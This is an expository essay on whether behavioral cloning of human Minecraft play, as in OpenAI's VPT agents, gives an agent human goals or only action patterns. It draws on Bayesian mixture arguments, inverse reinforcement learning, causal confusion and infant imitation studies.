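# Whether imitation training on human gameplay passes on human goals or only human action patterns

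## Minecraft, the agents trained on human play, and what would count as having a goal

In imitation learning, researchers collect records of what people did in various situations and adjust a machine until its actions match theirs. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that OpenAI trained to play the video game Minecraft using about 70,000 hours of video that players had posted online. The network chopped down trees, turned the wood into planks and built crafting tables, all without any reward for doing so.

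A person who chops down a tree in Minecraft usually wants the wood for something. The network trained on many such people may have acquired their goals, a way of guessing their goals, or only the habit of attacking tree trunks. The same question applies to language models, which learn from human text by much the same method. It is easier to study in Minecraft because the reasons behind most moves are plain and an experimenter can rearrange the world and watch what the agent does next.

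### Survival mode and the road to a diamond pickaxe

Minecraft's world is made of cubic blocks, most of which a player can break, carry and place elsewhere. In survival mode, the player arrives in a newly generated landscape with nothing and has to gather or craft every item while managing health and hunger and dealing with the monsters that come out at night. Players decide for themselves what to do. Some build castles, some raid villages, and some go straight underground.

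Minecraft's tools have to be made in a certain order. Hitting a tree trunk for about three seconds yields a log. Logs become planks, and planks become sticks and a crafting table, which allows more complicated recipes. At the table, planks and sticks make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine cobblestone. Cobblestone makes a furnace and a stone pickaxe. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and the furnace smelts the ore into ingots for an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds. Three diamonds and two sticks make a diamond pickaxe. Nearly everything in this sequence is a means to something later in it, so the sequence is useful for asking about goals.

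Baker and colleagues timed paid players on parts of the sequence. The game registers 20 actions a second.

| Item | Median time for a proficient player | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 50 seconds | about 970 |
| Wooden tools | 1.2 minutes | 1,390 |
| Stone tools | 2.3 minutes | 2,790 |
| Diamond pickaxe | over 20 minutes | over 24,000 |

The last row is only a lower bound. The researchers gave players 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe from a fresh world, and fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so there was no median to report. The early steps are also hard for an untrained machine. Collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which a program that presses keys at random will practically never produce.

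### How OpenAI built VPT

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent has seen into probabilities over its next action. VPT's policy is a neural network that takes in the game screen, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and outputs probabilities for keypresses and mouse movements. Behavioral cloning trains a policy to predict the action that a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. It needs recordings of those actions, which web video doesn't include. The video shows a log breaking, but not the player pressing the mouse button.

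OpenAI got around this by hiring contractors at $20 an hour and giving them a version of the game that logged their keys and mouse. At first their only instruction was to play survival mode as they normally would. The researchers used 1,962 hours of this play, including some sessions devoted to collecting wood, to train a labeling model, which they call an "inverse dynamics model". It takes in 128 frames of video, about six seconds, and infers the action at each frame from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do. If the inventory is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player pressed the E key, whatever the reason. On recordings held back from training, the labeling model got 90.6 percent of keypresses right and accounted for 97 percent of the variance in mouse movements.

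Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" turned up about 270,000 hours of video. A filter trained on 8,800 hand-labeled images removed other game modes and footage with channel logos or a streamer's face, which left about 70,000 hours. The labeling model filled in the missing actions. The researchers also removed frames in which the player did nothing, because early cloned models stood idle far more than people do.

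Then came the cloning itself, which adjusts the network to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Here o₁ to oₜ are the frames up to the present moment, aₜ is the action the labeling model assigned to that moment, and π is the probability the policy gave that action. An action given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, one given 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. No term depends on what the action led to. A player's step into lava adds as much to the sum as her mining a diamond if the policy gave both the same probability.

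Reinforcement learning (RL) works differently. The agent acts by trial and error, and training makes actions more likely when more reward follows them. OpenAI used it only at the last stage, and the result was a family of related networks, of which four matter most:

- The foundation model is the network after cloning on the 70,000 hours of web video. It has half a billion adjustable parameters.
- The early-game model is the foundation model after more cloning on about 3,000 hours from the same collection. These are the opening five minutes of videos with descriptions along the lines of "new world" or "let's play episode 1".
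- The house-building model is the foundation model after more cloning on about 420 hours of paid play, in which contractors had ten minutes to build a basic house out of dirt, wood and sand. Many of them started by making wooden and stone tools.
- The diamond agent is a half-size early-game model after RL on rewards for each item leading to a diamond pickaxe. Training ran for about 1.4 million ten-minute games, and the finished agent makes the pickaxe in 2.5 percent of its games.

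VPT is no longer the strongest Minecraft player. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports an agent that obtained diamonds after learning from recordings alone, with a hundredth of VPT's data. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four general-purpose coding agents finished the game in October 2026. They wrote 2,783 small programs and killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, in just over 27 hours. The goals of these newer agents are easy to trace. Hafner's agent practiced against rewards inside a learned simulation of the game, and the Gemini agents read their objective in a paragraph of instructions. The three cloned VPT models had no reward and no instructions, so any purpose in them has to come from the people they copied.

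### Action patterns, guessed intentions and goals

Suppose the foundation model walks up to an oak and holds down the attack button until a log drops. This behavior has at least three possible explanations.

An agent trained on human play may have learned only action patterns, which are regularities in which actions follow which sights and earlier actions, regardless of the outcome. For example, attacking becomes likely when a trunk fills the middle of the screen, and opening the crafting menu becomes likely when logs have piled up in the inventory. A large enough set of these patterns could produce hours of competent play, though none of them would include an outcome.

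Or the network could be doing intent inference, which means working out from the frames so far what the demonstrator is trying to do, and using that to predict the next action. A player who has spent a minute stacking dirt in a square is probably building a house, and will use the next log differently from a player on the way to a cave. The VPT researchers expected cloning to require something like this. In its announcement of the project, OpenAI describes the task as one that "requires inferring what the person wants to do and how to accomplish it". A network can infer a purpose without having it, just as a chess commentator can predict that White will attack the king without caring who wins. This distinction is harder to draw once the policy is playing, because the earlier actions in its input are now its own. If they look like the start of a house, house-building actions become more likely,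 and those make the next frames look even more like a house builder's. From the outside, this is hard to distinguish from sticking to a plan.

The remaining possibility is a goal of the agent's own, meaning an outcome that the agent keeps bringing about when the usual route is blocked, changed or already partly done. This definition concerns behavior, not whether the network feels anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a related but more formal definition, which counts a system as an agent only if it would switch to a different policy once its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Read strictly, this definition also excludes most trained networks, because their weights no longer change after training and so they can't adjust to new rules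 of cause and effect. Kenton and colleagues accept that the agent in such cases is the whole training process, not the policy it produced. The first definition is looser, and a frozen policy can meet it by, for example, taking another path when a wall appears on the screen, provided that training left it able to do so.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents, and that behavioral methods of detecting them depend on contested definitions of "goal" and "agent". This seems a fair objection to a general theory of goals, but it has less force against a narrow question, such as whether an agent that already has enough wood still goes looking for a tree.

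### Why ordinary play cannot settle it

A policy that imitated perfectly would, after any stretch of recorded play, give each action the same probability that human players would. In a new world, it would reach each item about as often as people do and by the same routes. It would look purposeful because the people it copies were purposeful. All three accounts fit this policy equally well. Comparing training losses doesn't help to distinguish the accounts either, since two networks that output the same probabilities on the recorded frames have the same loss, even if they would behave differently in situations the recordings don't contain.

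So the evidence has to come from games altered in fairly strange ways. Over 70,000 hours, many players will have found their way blocked or opened a chest that held just what they needed, and a policy could have learned the human response to that as one more pattern. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make the general case for this approach in *Position*. They argue that task scores don't show what process produced them, and that researchers should study AI agents as the behavioral sciences study other behaving systems, by observing them and then disturbing something. For a Minecraft agent, there are five obvious things to try.

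- Block the usual route. Fence off the nearest trees. An agent with wood as its goal goes around, digs under or finds other trees, while one that runs on patterns may go on punching the fence.
- Hand over a finished step. Start the agent with logs already in its inventory. If the logs were for a crafting table, it can skip the trees.
- Add a decoy, something that looks like the usual target and is useless for the purpose.
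- Offer a shortcut, such as diamond ore within reach in the first seconds of the game, along with the iron pickaxe needed to mine it.
- Demonstrate a failed attempt. Let the agent learn from someone who tries to do a thing and misses, and see whether it copies the miss or completes the act.

In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) tried three of these on the diamond agent. They gave it logs, set a block of diamond ore beside a tree, and stood a villager in brown clothes under some leaves. The agent sometimes punched the villager to death. The policy draws each action at random from its probabilities, so the same starting position can lead to quite different games, and they found such observations uninformative without hundreds or even thousands of repetitions.

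A failed test can also mislead when an agent has a goal but misjudges its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that never reaches its destination in a grid may still be acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of where things are. The researchers therefore decoded that picture from the network's internal activity and checked the agent's moves against it.

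Passing a test can also be ambiguous. A very good predictor of human players would predict that someone who wants wood will walk around a fence, and if it acts on its predictions, it will walk around the fence too. The first four tests are therefore better at exposing bare action patterns than at distinguishing intent inference from a goal of the agent's own. To distinguish those two, an experimenter would have to change the evidence about who is playing, for example by starting the agent inside somebody's half-built house. A purpose inferred from the preceding frames should change when they do, while a goal of the agent's own should persist, at least for a while.

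The failed-attempt test comes from developmental psychology. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, divided forty 18-month-old children into four groups of ten and gave each child five unfamiliar objects, one of them a dumbbell that comes apart with a hard pull. One group saw an adult complete the intended act with each object. Another saw the adult only try and fail (with the dumbbell, a hand slipped off the end every time). The children who saw only failures completed the act in 40 of 50 trials, compared with 38 of 50 for those who had seen it done and 22 of 100 in the two control groups. In a second experiment, 60 percent of children pulled the dumbbell apart after watching a person fail, but only 10 percent did so after a mechanical pincer made the same slipping movements. Other researchers have tested whether infants decline to copy an act when they see the reason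 for it. In the best-known version, 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead, either with her hands free or while holding a blanket around herself. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* reports that 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when her hands had been free and only 4 of 14 when they had been occupied, as if the infants understood that she used her head because her hands were busy. But when infants could first get used to seeing her hands occupied, 11 of 15 copied the head touch, which suggests that the unusual posture had distracted the infants who didn't copy her. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* found no significant difference, with 10 of 20 infants copying when the adult's hands were covered and 4 of 10 when they were visible. Meltzoff's evidence looks stronger than the evidence from the lamp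 studies.

The children in Meltzoff's failed-attempt group would score badly by the standard of behavioral cloning, because they did what the demonstrator was trying to do instead of copying the failed attempt. The demonstrator's recorded actions end with a hand slipping off a dumbbell, and a policy trained on them lowers its loss by slipping too. Inferring the demonstrator's goal could still help such a policy if it made the demonstrator's next movement easier to predict.

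## How predicting a player's next action can require inferring the player's purpose

When people play a game for different reasons, knowing a player's purpose makes her next action easier to predict, and we can use basic probability theory to calculate by how much.

### The best prediction for a mixed crowd

As described above, cloning minimizes the sum of −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ). Let h stand for the history, meaning all the frames up to the present one. Players who share a history will still go on to do different things. If a fraction p(a | h) of them take action a, the policy's average loss at that point is

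−Σₐ p(a | h) log π(a | h)

which is smallest when π(a | h) equals p(a | h) for every action.

Now suppose that each player has a purpose g, such as building a house, and that players with that purpose follow a policy of their own, π_g. The share of all players who take an action is then an average over these groups, in which each group counts in proportion to how many of the players with this history belong to it:

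π(a | h) = Σ_g p(g | h) π_g(a | h)

Here p(g | h) is the probability that a player with history h has purpose g. Bayes' rule gives this probability by multiplying how common the purpose is among players in general by how likely someone with that purpose would be to have acted this way so far, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The training loss has no term for purposes, but the best prediction depends on them because people who want different things do different things. Inferring what a writer is trying to do helps a model predict text for the same reason.

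Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) treat imitation this way in *Shaking the foundations*, with the expert's task and intentions as hidden variables. They point out that sampling an action from the mixture is equivalent to sampling a purpose from p(g | h) and then acting as someone with that purpose would.

For a worked example, imagine that the recordings contain only house-builders and toolmakers, who behave as follows.

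| Purpose | Share of players | Make sticks | Open the crafting table next |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-builder | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Toolmaker | 50% | 80% | 90% |

Of every 100 players, 10 house-builders and 40 toolmakers make sticks, so a player who has just made sticks is a toolmaker with probability 0.8. A clone that ignored the sticks would weight the two groups equally and predict a 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60 chance that the player opens the crafting table. If it took the sticks into account, it would predict 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78. When the player does open the table, using the sticks reduces the clone's loss from 0.51 to 0.25 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms).

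When the player does something else, the better-informed clone has the higher loss, 1.51 nats instead of 0.92. But that happens only 22 percent of the time, and on average the clone's loss is 0.07 nats lower. The difference is small, but 70,000 hours of play at 20 actions a second come to about five billion actions to predict. Knowing each stick-maker's purpose for certain would lower the loss by another 0.14 nats, so further clues to that purpose can also help the clone predict.

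A network could make this saving without inferring purposes, just by learning that players who have made sticks open the crafting table 78 percent of the time, which is an action pattern. Inferring the purpose becomes more efficient as the number of clues grows. Twenty yes-or-no clues can combine in over a million ways, and the recordings would contain few examples, or none, of most combinations. If the network keeps a running estimate of the purpose instead, each clue needs only one adjustment. Sticks multiply the odds that the player is a toolmaker by four, since toolmakers are four times as likely to make them, and a freshly laid dirt floor might divide the odds by three. Multiplying this way is exact only if the clues are independent among players who share a purpose. The same estimate then helps with every later prediction, from what the player does with a log to where she walks. Training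 therefore favors inferring purposes when many clues bear on a few common ones, but doesn't guarantee it. VPT also has fewer clues available than this suggests, because its memory covers only six seconds, as Jucys and colleagues note, and it can use older clues only if their effects are still visible on the screen.

A finding from Minecraft fits this account but doesn't prove it. Baker and colleagues found that their labeling model was about a hundred times as data-efficient as a cloned policy, which can't see later frames. Having to guess what players intend may explain part of the gap, but some of it must come from the irregularity of human play, which would remain even if every player announced her goal.

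The other finding comes from *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran the early-game model over recordings of human play and looked for moments when its loss jumped. They reasoned from a mixture much like the one above. Players rarely switch activities, so a good predictor gives most of its probability to actions that belong to the current activity, and its loss should jump at the first action of a new one. The researchers cut the recordings at these jumps and at events in the game's logs, then used the pieces to retrain two Minecraft agents that follow instructions. Average performance on short tasks improved by 64 percent for one agent and 52 percent for the other, so the cuts must have fallen in sensible places. But the loss of a network that had learned only that attacking usually follows attacking would jump at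 many of the same moments. The loss was also a poor guide to when players started crafting, a fairly important activity in Minecraft, because crafting involves no abrupt change in mouse movement. The researchers needed the logs to find those switches.

### What the loss leaves out

In the formula, the guess about the player's purpose only sets how much weight each possible purpose gets in predicting the next action. After the sticks, the ideal clone acts like a toolmaker with probability 0.8 and like a house-builder with probability 0.2. If toolmakers wander off after sheep a tenth of the time, the clone does too when it acts like a toolmaker. If a clone correctly inferred that the player wanted a pickaxe but then made it more efficiently than she would have, its loss would be higher.

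Maia-2, for example, is a chess network that predicts the moves of human players with a given skill rating, including their mistakes. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. To test whether the low setting makes the network fail to detect features of the position, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes tested for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, and were right about 96 percent of the time at every rating.

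They then retrained only the network's last layer to predict the best moves. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14 to 83 percent. The retraining supplied the right answers, so the result doesn't show that Maia-2 had a suppressed goal of playing well. But the network already contained the information needed for a good move before the retraining, and it had learned to blunder because players at that rating do. Similarly, a model trained to imitate Minecraft players could represent that a player wants diamonds and still correctly predict that she is about to walk into lava.

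### Working backward from behavior to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the purpose directly. Ordinary RL finds behavior that earns a given reward, while the inverse problem, as Ng and Russell (2000) define it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is to find a reward that the observed behavior would maximize. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe this as learning why an expert acts as she does, whereas ordinary imitation learns how she acts. A learner that has found the right reward can work out what to do in situations the expert never faced, and it may do better than she would.

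Many different rewards fit the same behavior, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. A reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, because no action is then worse than any other. In a less trivial case, a player who chops wood, makes sticks and ends up with a pickaxe may value only the pickaxe, enjoy collecting every item on the way, or care only about the diamonds she hopes to mine.

Differences between rewards that lead to the same behavior don't matter much until the game changes. Suppose a player keeps breaking a kind of block that yields ore half the time and gravel half the time. She may value ore and gravel at 1 each, ore at 2 and gravel at 0, or ore at 0 and gravel at 2. Breaking a block is worth 1 on average in every case, so she would behave the same way. If the rules change so that the block always yields ore, breaking it is worth 1, 2 or 0 to her, respectively, and if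 it is worth 0 she should stop.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this. Under the standard assumptions about how behavior reflects rewards, two rewards that both fit what someone does under one set of rules can disagree about another set as much as any two rewards can, even if the rules differ only slightly. This is the worst case, and recordings made under several sets of rules would narrow the possibilities. Minecraft generates a new landscape for every game, but survival mode keeps the same rules for crafting and mining.

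Real players also make mistakes, so an inverse method needs a theory of how they err before it can learn anything from their actions. A player who walks into lava may have done so by accident or on purpose, and the recording alone doesn't show which. The simplest theory is that people always act optimally. Skalse and Abate find that with methods based on this theory, any departure from optimal play risks wrong conclusions about the reward.

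Behavioral cloning doesn't require choosing a reward, but the same ambiguity limits what it can teach. If two purposes lead to the same actions in every recorded situation, the training objective doesn't determine which one the clone will act on in an altered game where they lead to different actions.

### When imitators outplay the people they copied

Models trained to imitate people sometimes do better than everyone they learned from, which might suggest that they learned the players' goal as well as their moves. In the best-known case, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to continue records of human chess games from Lichess, limiting each network to games by players rated up to a set level. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

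They did this only after the researchers lowered the sampling temperature, which shifts probability toward the most likely moves. Zhang and colleagues prove that without this step, an ideal clone can't beat its best teacher, at least if all the teachers contribute equally to every position. The clone imitates each teacher equally often, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best teacher's score. At a temperature near zero, the network almost always plays the most likely move, which amounts to taking a majority vote among the teachers.

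Suppose 40 percent of players find the right move in a position and the other 60 percent are spread across six blunders. A plain clone plays the right move 40 percent of the time, and almost every time if its sampling temperature is near zero. But if the 60 percent all make the same mistake, the clone makes that mistake almost every time at low temperature. An imitator that had learned to aim for a win, and could work out which moves help, should do better than the players in both cases. Positions where most players make the same mistake can therefore distinguish an imitator that is trying to win from one that copies the most common move.

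The limited evidence favors the majority move. The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that these players' choices in common positions varied less than those of the lower-rated groups. They think this left the vote with fewer independent errors to cancel. They also say their results show only denoising of errors, not new abstract reasoning.

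In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect using invented facts, so they could control which experts were wrong about which facts. They trained a language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20 percent of the facts right and made errors independently. The model answered over 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. As the researchers note, real nonexperts often share misconceptions, so their most common answer may be wrong. A model can still do better than its sources if people who know a subject write about it more often than people who don't. This improvement also depends on which answers are common in the data, and it doesn't require the model to have a goal of being right.

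A vote would help even less in Minecraft. Nearly all chess players want to win, so when they disagree about a position, usually somebody is making a mistake. Minecraft players in the same spot may act differently because they want different things, and the most likely action is then the one that suits the most popular purposes. VPT samples its actions from the probabilities it has learned, so it doesn't use this kind of vote anyway.

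### Looking for goals inside cloned networks

The mixture formula gives an ideal predictor's output. A real network might approximate that output with or without an internal estimate of p(g | h). Several recent studies bear on whether such estimates exist.

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) clones a separate policy for each of several known goals, then picks the goal whose clone best matches the start of a new demonstration. In one example, a person likes to walk to the grocery store through a park to the north. If she sets off to the east, a method that assumes efficient behavior can't tell whether she is going to the store or to work, because east is an efficient start for both. Clones trained on her habits make work the likelier destination. In tests on a small grid where the demonstrators had such habits, the cloned policies identified goals almost perfectly, while a method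 based on optimal behavior scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So even habits can carry a lot of information about goals. But the researchers had already sorted the training demonstrations by goal, and the inference comes from comparing the clones, not from inside any one of them.

*Act with Intent* (2026) trains a single robot policy to infer the demonstrator's intent as an internal state. When the researchers replaced this state with zeros and left all other inputs unchanged, average success on four simulated tasks fell from 85.5 to 45.5 percent. The policy's actions clearly depended on the inferred intent, although some of the drop may have come from using a value that never occurred in training. The policy was also trained on explicit targets for the intent, which plain cloning doesn't provide.

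*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative study for VPT. The demonstrators were programs that moved around a 7-by-7 grid and stepped on colored cells in a set order. Each route combined three subgoals from a set of four, and each subgoal was to visit a particular pair of colors one after the other. The researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use, on recordings of these routes to predict the demonstrators' next actions. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels.

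Linear probes could nonetheless read the current subgoal from the network's internal activity. Their accuracy rose from about 30 percent in the early layers to about 50 percent around the middle, compared with about 25 percent for blind guessing. The probes were tested at every step, including early ones when several subgoals still fitted the moves, which helps explain the modest accuracy. Their confidence in the right answer grew as the demonstrator's moves revealed more about the subgoal, as an estimate of p(g | h) should.

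A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Kobayashi and colleagues also intervened on the network's activity. For each subgoal, they trained a small linear adjustment to the activity in the middle of the network, leaving the network itself unchanged. When they switched these adjustments on in the right order, the network had a high success rate on routes of six subgoals, which were twice as long as any in training and combined subgoals in new ways. In a harder version with a simulated four-legged robot, a second network had learned suitable adjustments without labels. Switching on the one for "go to blue" partway through a run raised the share of runs that reached blue from 23 to 36 percent. The robot sometimes turned around to get there, which the demonstrators had rarely done.

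Cloning had therefore given these networks more than fixed sequences of moves. They could estimate where a demonstrator was heading, and they could head for a chosen place themselves when the researchers adjusted their internal state to specify it. The networks still didn't have a goal of their own in these tests, because the researchers picked the destination and kept the adjustment switched on. When the networks ran freely, they completed the long routes about once in a million attempts and mostly reproduced sequences like those in the recordings. Nobody had told them which route to take, so the low completion rate is not quite a failure to pursue a goal. But the similarity to the recordings suggests that their choice of subgoals came from the order in which the demonstrators had visited them.

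It isn't certain that VPT learned anything similar. Kobayashi's demonstrators pursued a few well-defined subgoals by short routes, while human players are much messier. Random errors in the demonstrations did little harm in the grid experiments, but a player who changes her mind halfway through building a house isn't making a random error. The networks were also trained to predict their next observation. When the researchers gave this second task very little weight, some networks failed to develop subgoal representations that the adjustments could use. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this was a quirk of their environment. If it wasn't, VPT could have the same problem, because it was trained only to predict the next action.

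## How copying can pick up habits without the reasons behind them

A clone can predict many of a player's actions from cues that merely occur alongside her reasons. Because the cues and the reasons appear together in the recordings, relying on one rather than the other makes little difference to the training loss, but it makes a large difference once the clone starts to play.

### Signs that accompany an action

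*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict nearly all of her braking from the light. When the network drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to use the pedestrian instead, and it drives better.

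Researchers call this causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues produced it in the video game Pong by printing a number on the screen that showed the player's previous action. Clones that could see the number were better at predicting the actions in demonstrations held back from training, but they scored fewer points when they played. Their paper also cites an earlier driving study in Grand Theft Auto V, where clones given a record of the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than clones without it but about twice as many collisions.

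The misleading sign can also be an object. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the bowl and reach to one side of it, which works until somebody moves the bowl. Minecraft's tree trunks usually have leaves above them, which may be why the diamond agent attacked a villager standing under leaves.

The most common misleading sign is the demonstrator's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver waiting at a red light. Her recorded actions are all "brake" until the light turns green, then all "throttle". A policy that always repeats her last action is wrong only once, when she sets off, but if it drives the car itself, it keeps braking and never moves.

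They expect this "copycat problem" wherever successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy's input reveals the previous one. To test for it, they cloned experts controlling six simulated robots and measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. The clones were more predictable than the experts in all six cases. For the humanoid robot, the network's prediction error was nearly forty times smaller for the clone than for the expert. The more predictable clones also tended to perform worse, and some clones of an expert that made a robot run never started to move.

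Minecraft meets both conditions, because players often hold one button down for seconds at a time and the screen shows the player's hand swinging. In the recordings used for *Game-TARS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an agent from ByteDance that plays Minecraft and other games, more than 90 percent of actions repeated the one before. A version trained with the ordinary loss predicted 59 percent of the players' actions correctly, but only 12 percent of the non-repeated ones. When the researchers changed the loss so that each further repetition counted half as much as the last, overall accuracy fell to 47 percent. However, accuracy on non-repeated actions rose to 39 percent, and the agent's success rate in combat tasks rose from 14.5 to 22.2 percent.

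A clone with a low loss may not be inferring what players want, because knowing a player's purpose helps most in predicting when she will do something different, and those moments make up a small share of the recordings. VPT can't just be repeating its previous action, since it starts and stops chopping trees. But once it has started, three seconds of steady chopping could come from a habit of continuing rather than a goal of getting the log.

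### Why early VPT models stood still

Human players press no keys and leave the mouse still in 35 percent of frames. Baker and colleagues found that their early clones often did so in more than 95 percent. They note that people pause to wait for something in the game, to take a moment between actions, or to get a glass of water. The screen may show a furnace that hasn't finished smelting, but it doesn't show that a player is thirsty or has returned to her desk. Frames recorded just after she leaves look the same as frames recorded just before she comes back, so the clone can learn only how often people start moving again.

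An ideal clone would still pause exactly as much as people do, but a small error in predicting when a pause ends can leave a clone idle for much longer. Suppose human pauses last five seconds on average, or 100 frames, so the chance of resuming at each idle frame is 1 in 100. If a clone begins pauses as often as people do but predicts a 1 in 3,500 chance of resuming, it will stand idle 95 percent of the time instead of 35 percent. This error adds only about 0.03 nats to its average loss on idle frames. A network that has learned to repeat the previous action could easily make it.

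During VPT's development, the researchers tried a version of the policy that chose each key independently. It idled far more than a version that chose most keys jointly, even though its training data contained no idle frames. Choosing keys independently can produce idling that no player showed. Suppose half of the players in some situation walk forward and attack, while the other half step left and drop an item. A policy that presses each of these four keys with probability one half, independently of the others, will press none of them one time in 16, although every player pressed two.

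The final VPT models learned from recordings without idle frames. The researchers later found that deleting only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better, but they had already trained their largest models. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) had the same trouble in *NitroGen* when they cloned play from more than 1,000 games. They kept only stretches of video in which players were pressing something at least half the time, which left 55 percent of their 71,000 hours. Their videos also included a real equivalent of the dashboard light, a picture of the player's controller with the pressed buttons lit up. The researchers used it to label the actions and then covered it before training the policy.

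*Game-TARS* objects to deleting idle frames because players sometimes need to wait. Deleting them removes the pauses when a player is waiting for a furnace as well as those when the player is getting a glass of water. This stops the clone from picking up a habit of idling, but it doesn't teach the clone when waiting is useful. Of the three accounts, the one in which clones learn only action patterns best fits the early clones' idling.

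### When a clone's own choices become evidence

While a clone is learning from recordings, each action is evidence about the person who took it. When the clone plays, its actions are random draws, but the network still processes the frames that follow as if a person had chosen those actions. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting errors self-delusions.

In the earlier example, half the players were house-builders and half were toolmakers, and toolmakers were four times as likely to make sticks. When a clone starts a new game, its input doesn't show which kind of player it is imitating, so it makes sticks with probability 0.5. If it makes them, its input then shows a player who has made sticks, and its estimate that this player is a toolmaker rises to 0.8. It then opens the crafting table with probability 0.78, and if it does, the estimate rises to 0.92. After these two random draws, the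 clone acts almost entirely like a toolmaker. If it had not made sticks, the estimate would have fallen to 0.2, and the clone would probably have built a house.

Ortega and colleagues argue that the clone shouldn't treat its own choice of action as evidence about the purpose g, and should update only on what happens as a result. They write the rule for choices as p(g | do(a)) = p(g), where do(a) means that the clone chose action a itself without knowing g. Under this rule, the estimate stays at 0.5 after the sticks, and the chance of opening the table is 0.60.

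In a simple example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained to copy the expert, but not shown where the prize is, picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it has won, because in the recordings the expert always found the prize.

The researchers also simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows which machine is best and chooses it in 60 percent of rounds. An imitator of this expert played three runs of twenty rounds each. When it counted its own choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in only one run. In another, it played a bad machine in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. When it learned only from the payouts, it chose the best machine almost every time in the last five rounds of all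 three runs.

A Minecraft clone may treat its own sticks as evidence of whether it is building a house or making tools. Whether this is a fault depends on what the recordings leave out. If players differ only in what they feel like doing, the clone is imitating them correctly. Over many games it would build houses and make tools as often as people do, and each game would look coherent. If its estimate of which project it was pursuing stayed fixed at 0.5, it would keep switching between the two.

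The problem arises when players have information that the clone lacks. A player who walks straight across an empty plain may be returning to a base she built in last week's episode. If a clone happens to walk in a straight line for a few seconds, it produces similar frames, which make it more likely to keep walking even though there is no base. Ortega and colleagues argue that more recordings wouldn't solve this, even if they contained every possible sequence of events, because the players would still have had information that the clone lacks. The problem is small when the missing information is visible on the screen. VPT's six-second memory also limits the problem, except when the clone's accidental actions leave something visible behind, such as the start of a wall.

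A clone can seem committed to a project that began by chance. It would behave this way if it inferred an intent from the preceding actions, but also if it had only learned a pattern linking sticks to crafting tables. A long run of consistent behavior is therefore weak evidence that the clone has a goal of its own.

### Small errors that lead somewhere new

Cloning trains a policy only on situations that the demonstrators reached. When the policy plays, each mistake changes the situation it faces next, and a few mistakes in a row can lead to one that none of the recordings contain, a problem Ross and Bagnell analyzed in 2010. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026) explain in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* that a cloned policy can behave erratically there because its training did not limit how sharply its actions could change between recorded situations.

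In the worst case, a clone never recovers from its first mistake, and the number of actions it spends off course grows roughly with the square of the playing time. Suppose it makes a mistake once in 10,000 actions. In a minute of Minecraft, which is 1,200 actions, it will spend an average of about 69 actions off course. In two minutes it will spend about 266, nearly four times as many. A clone that recovered immediately would average 0.12 bad actions in one minute and 0.24 in two.

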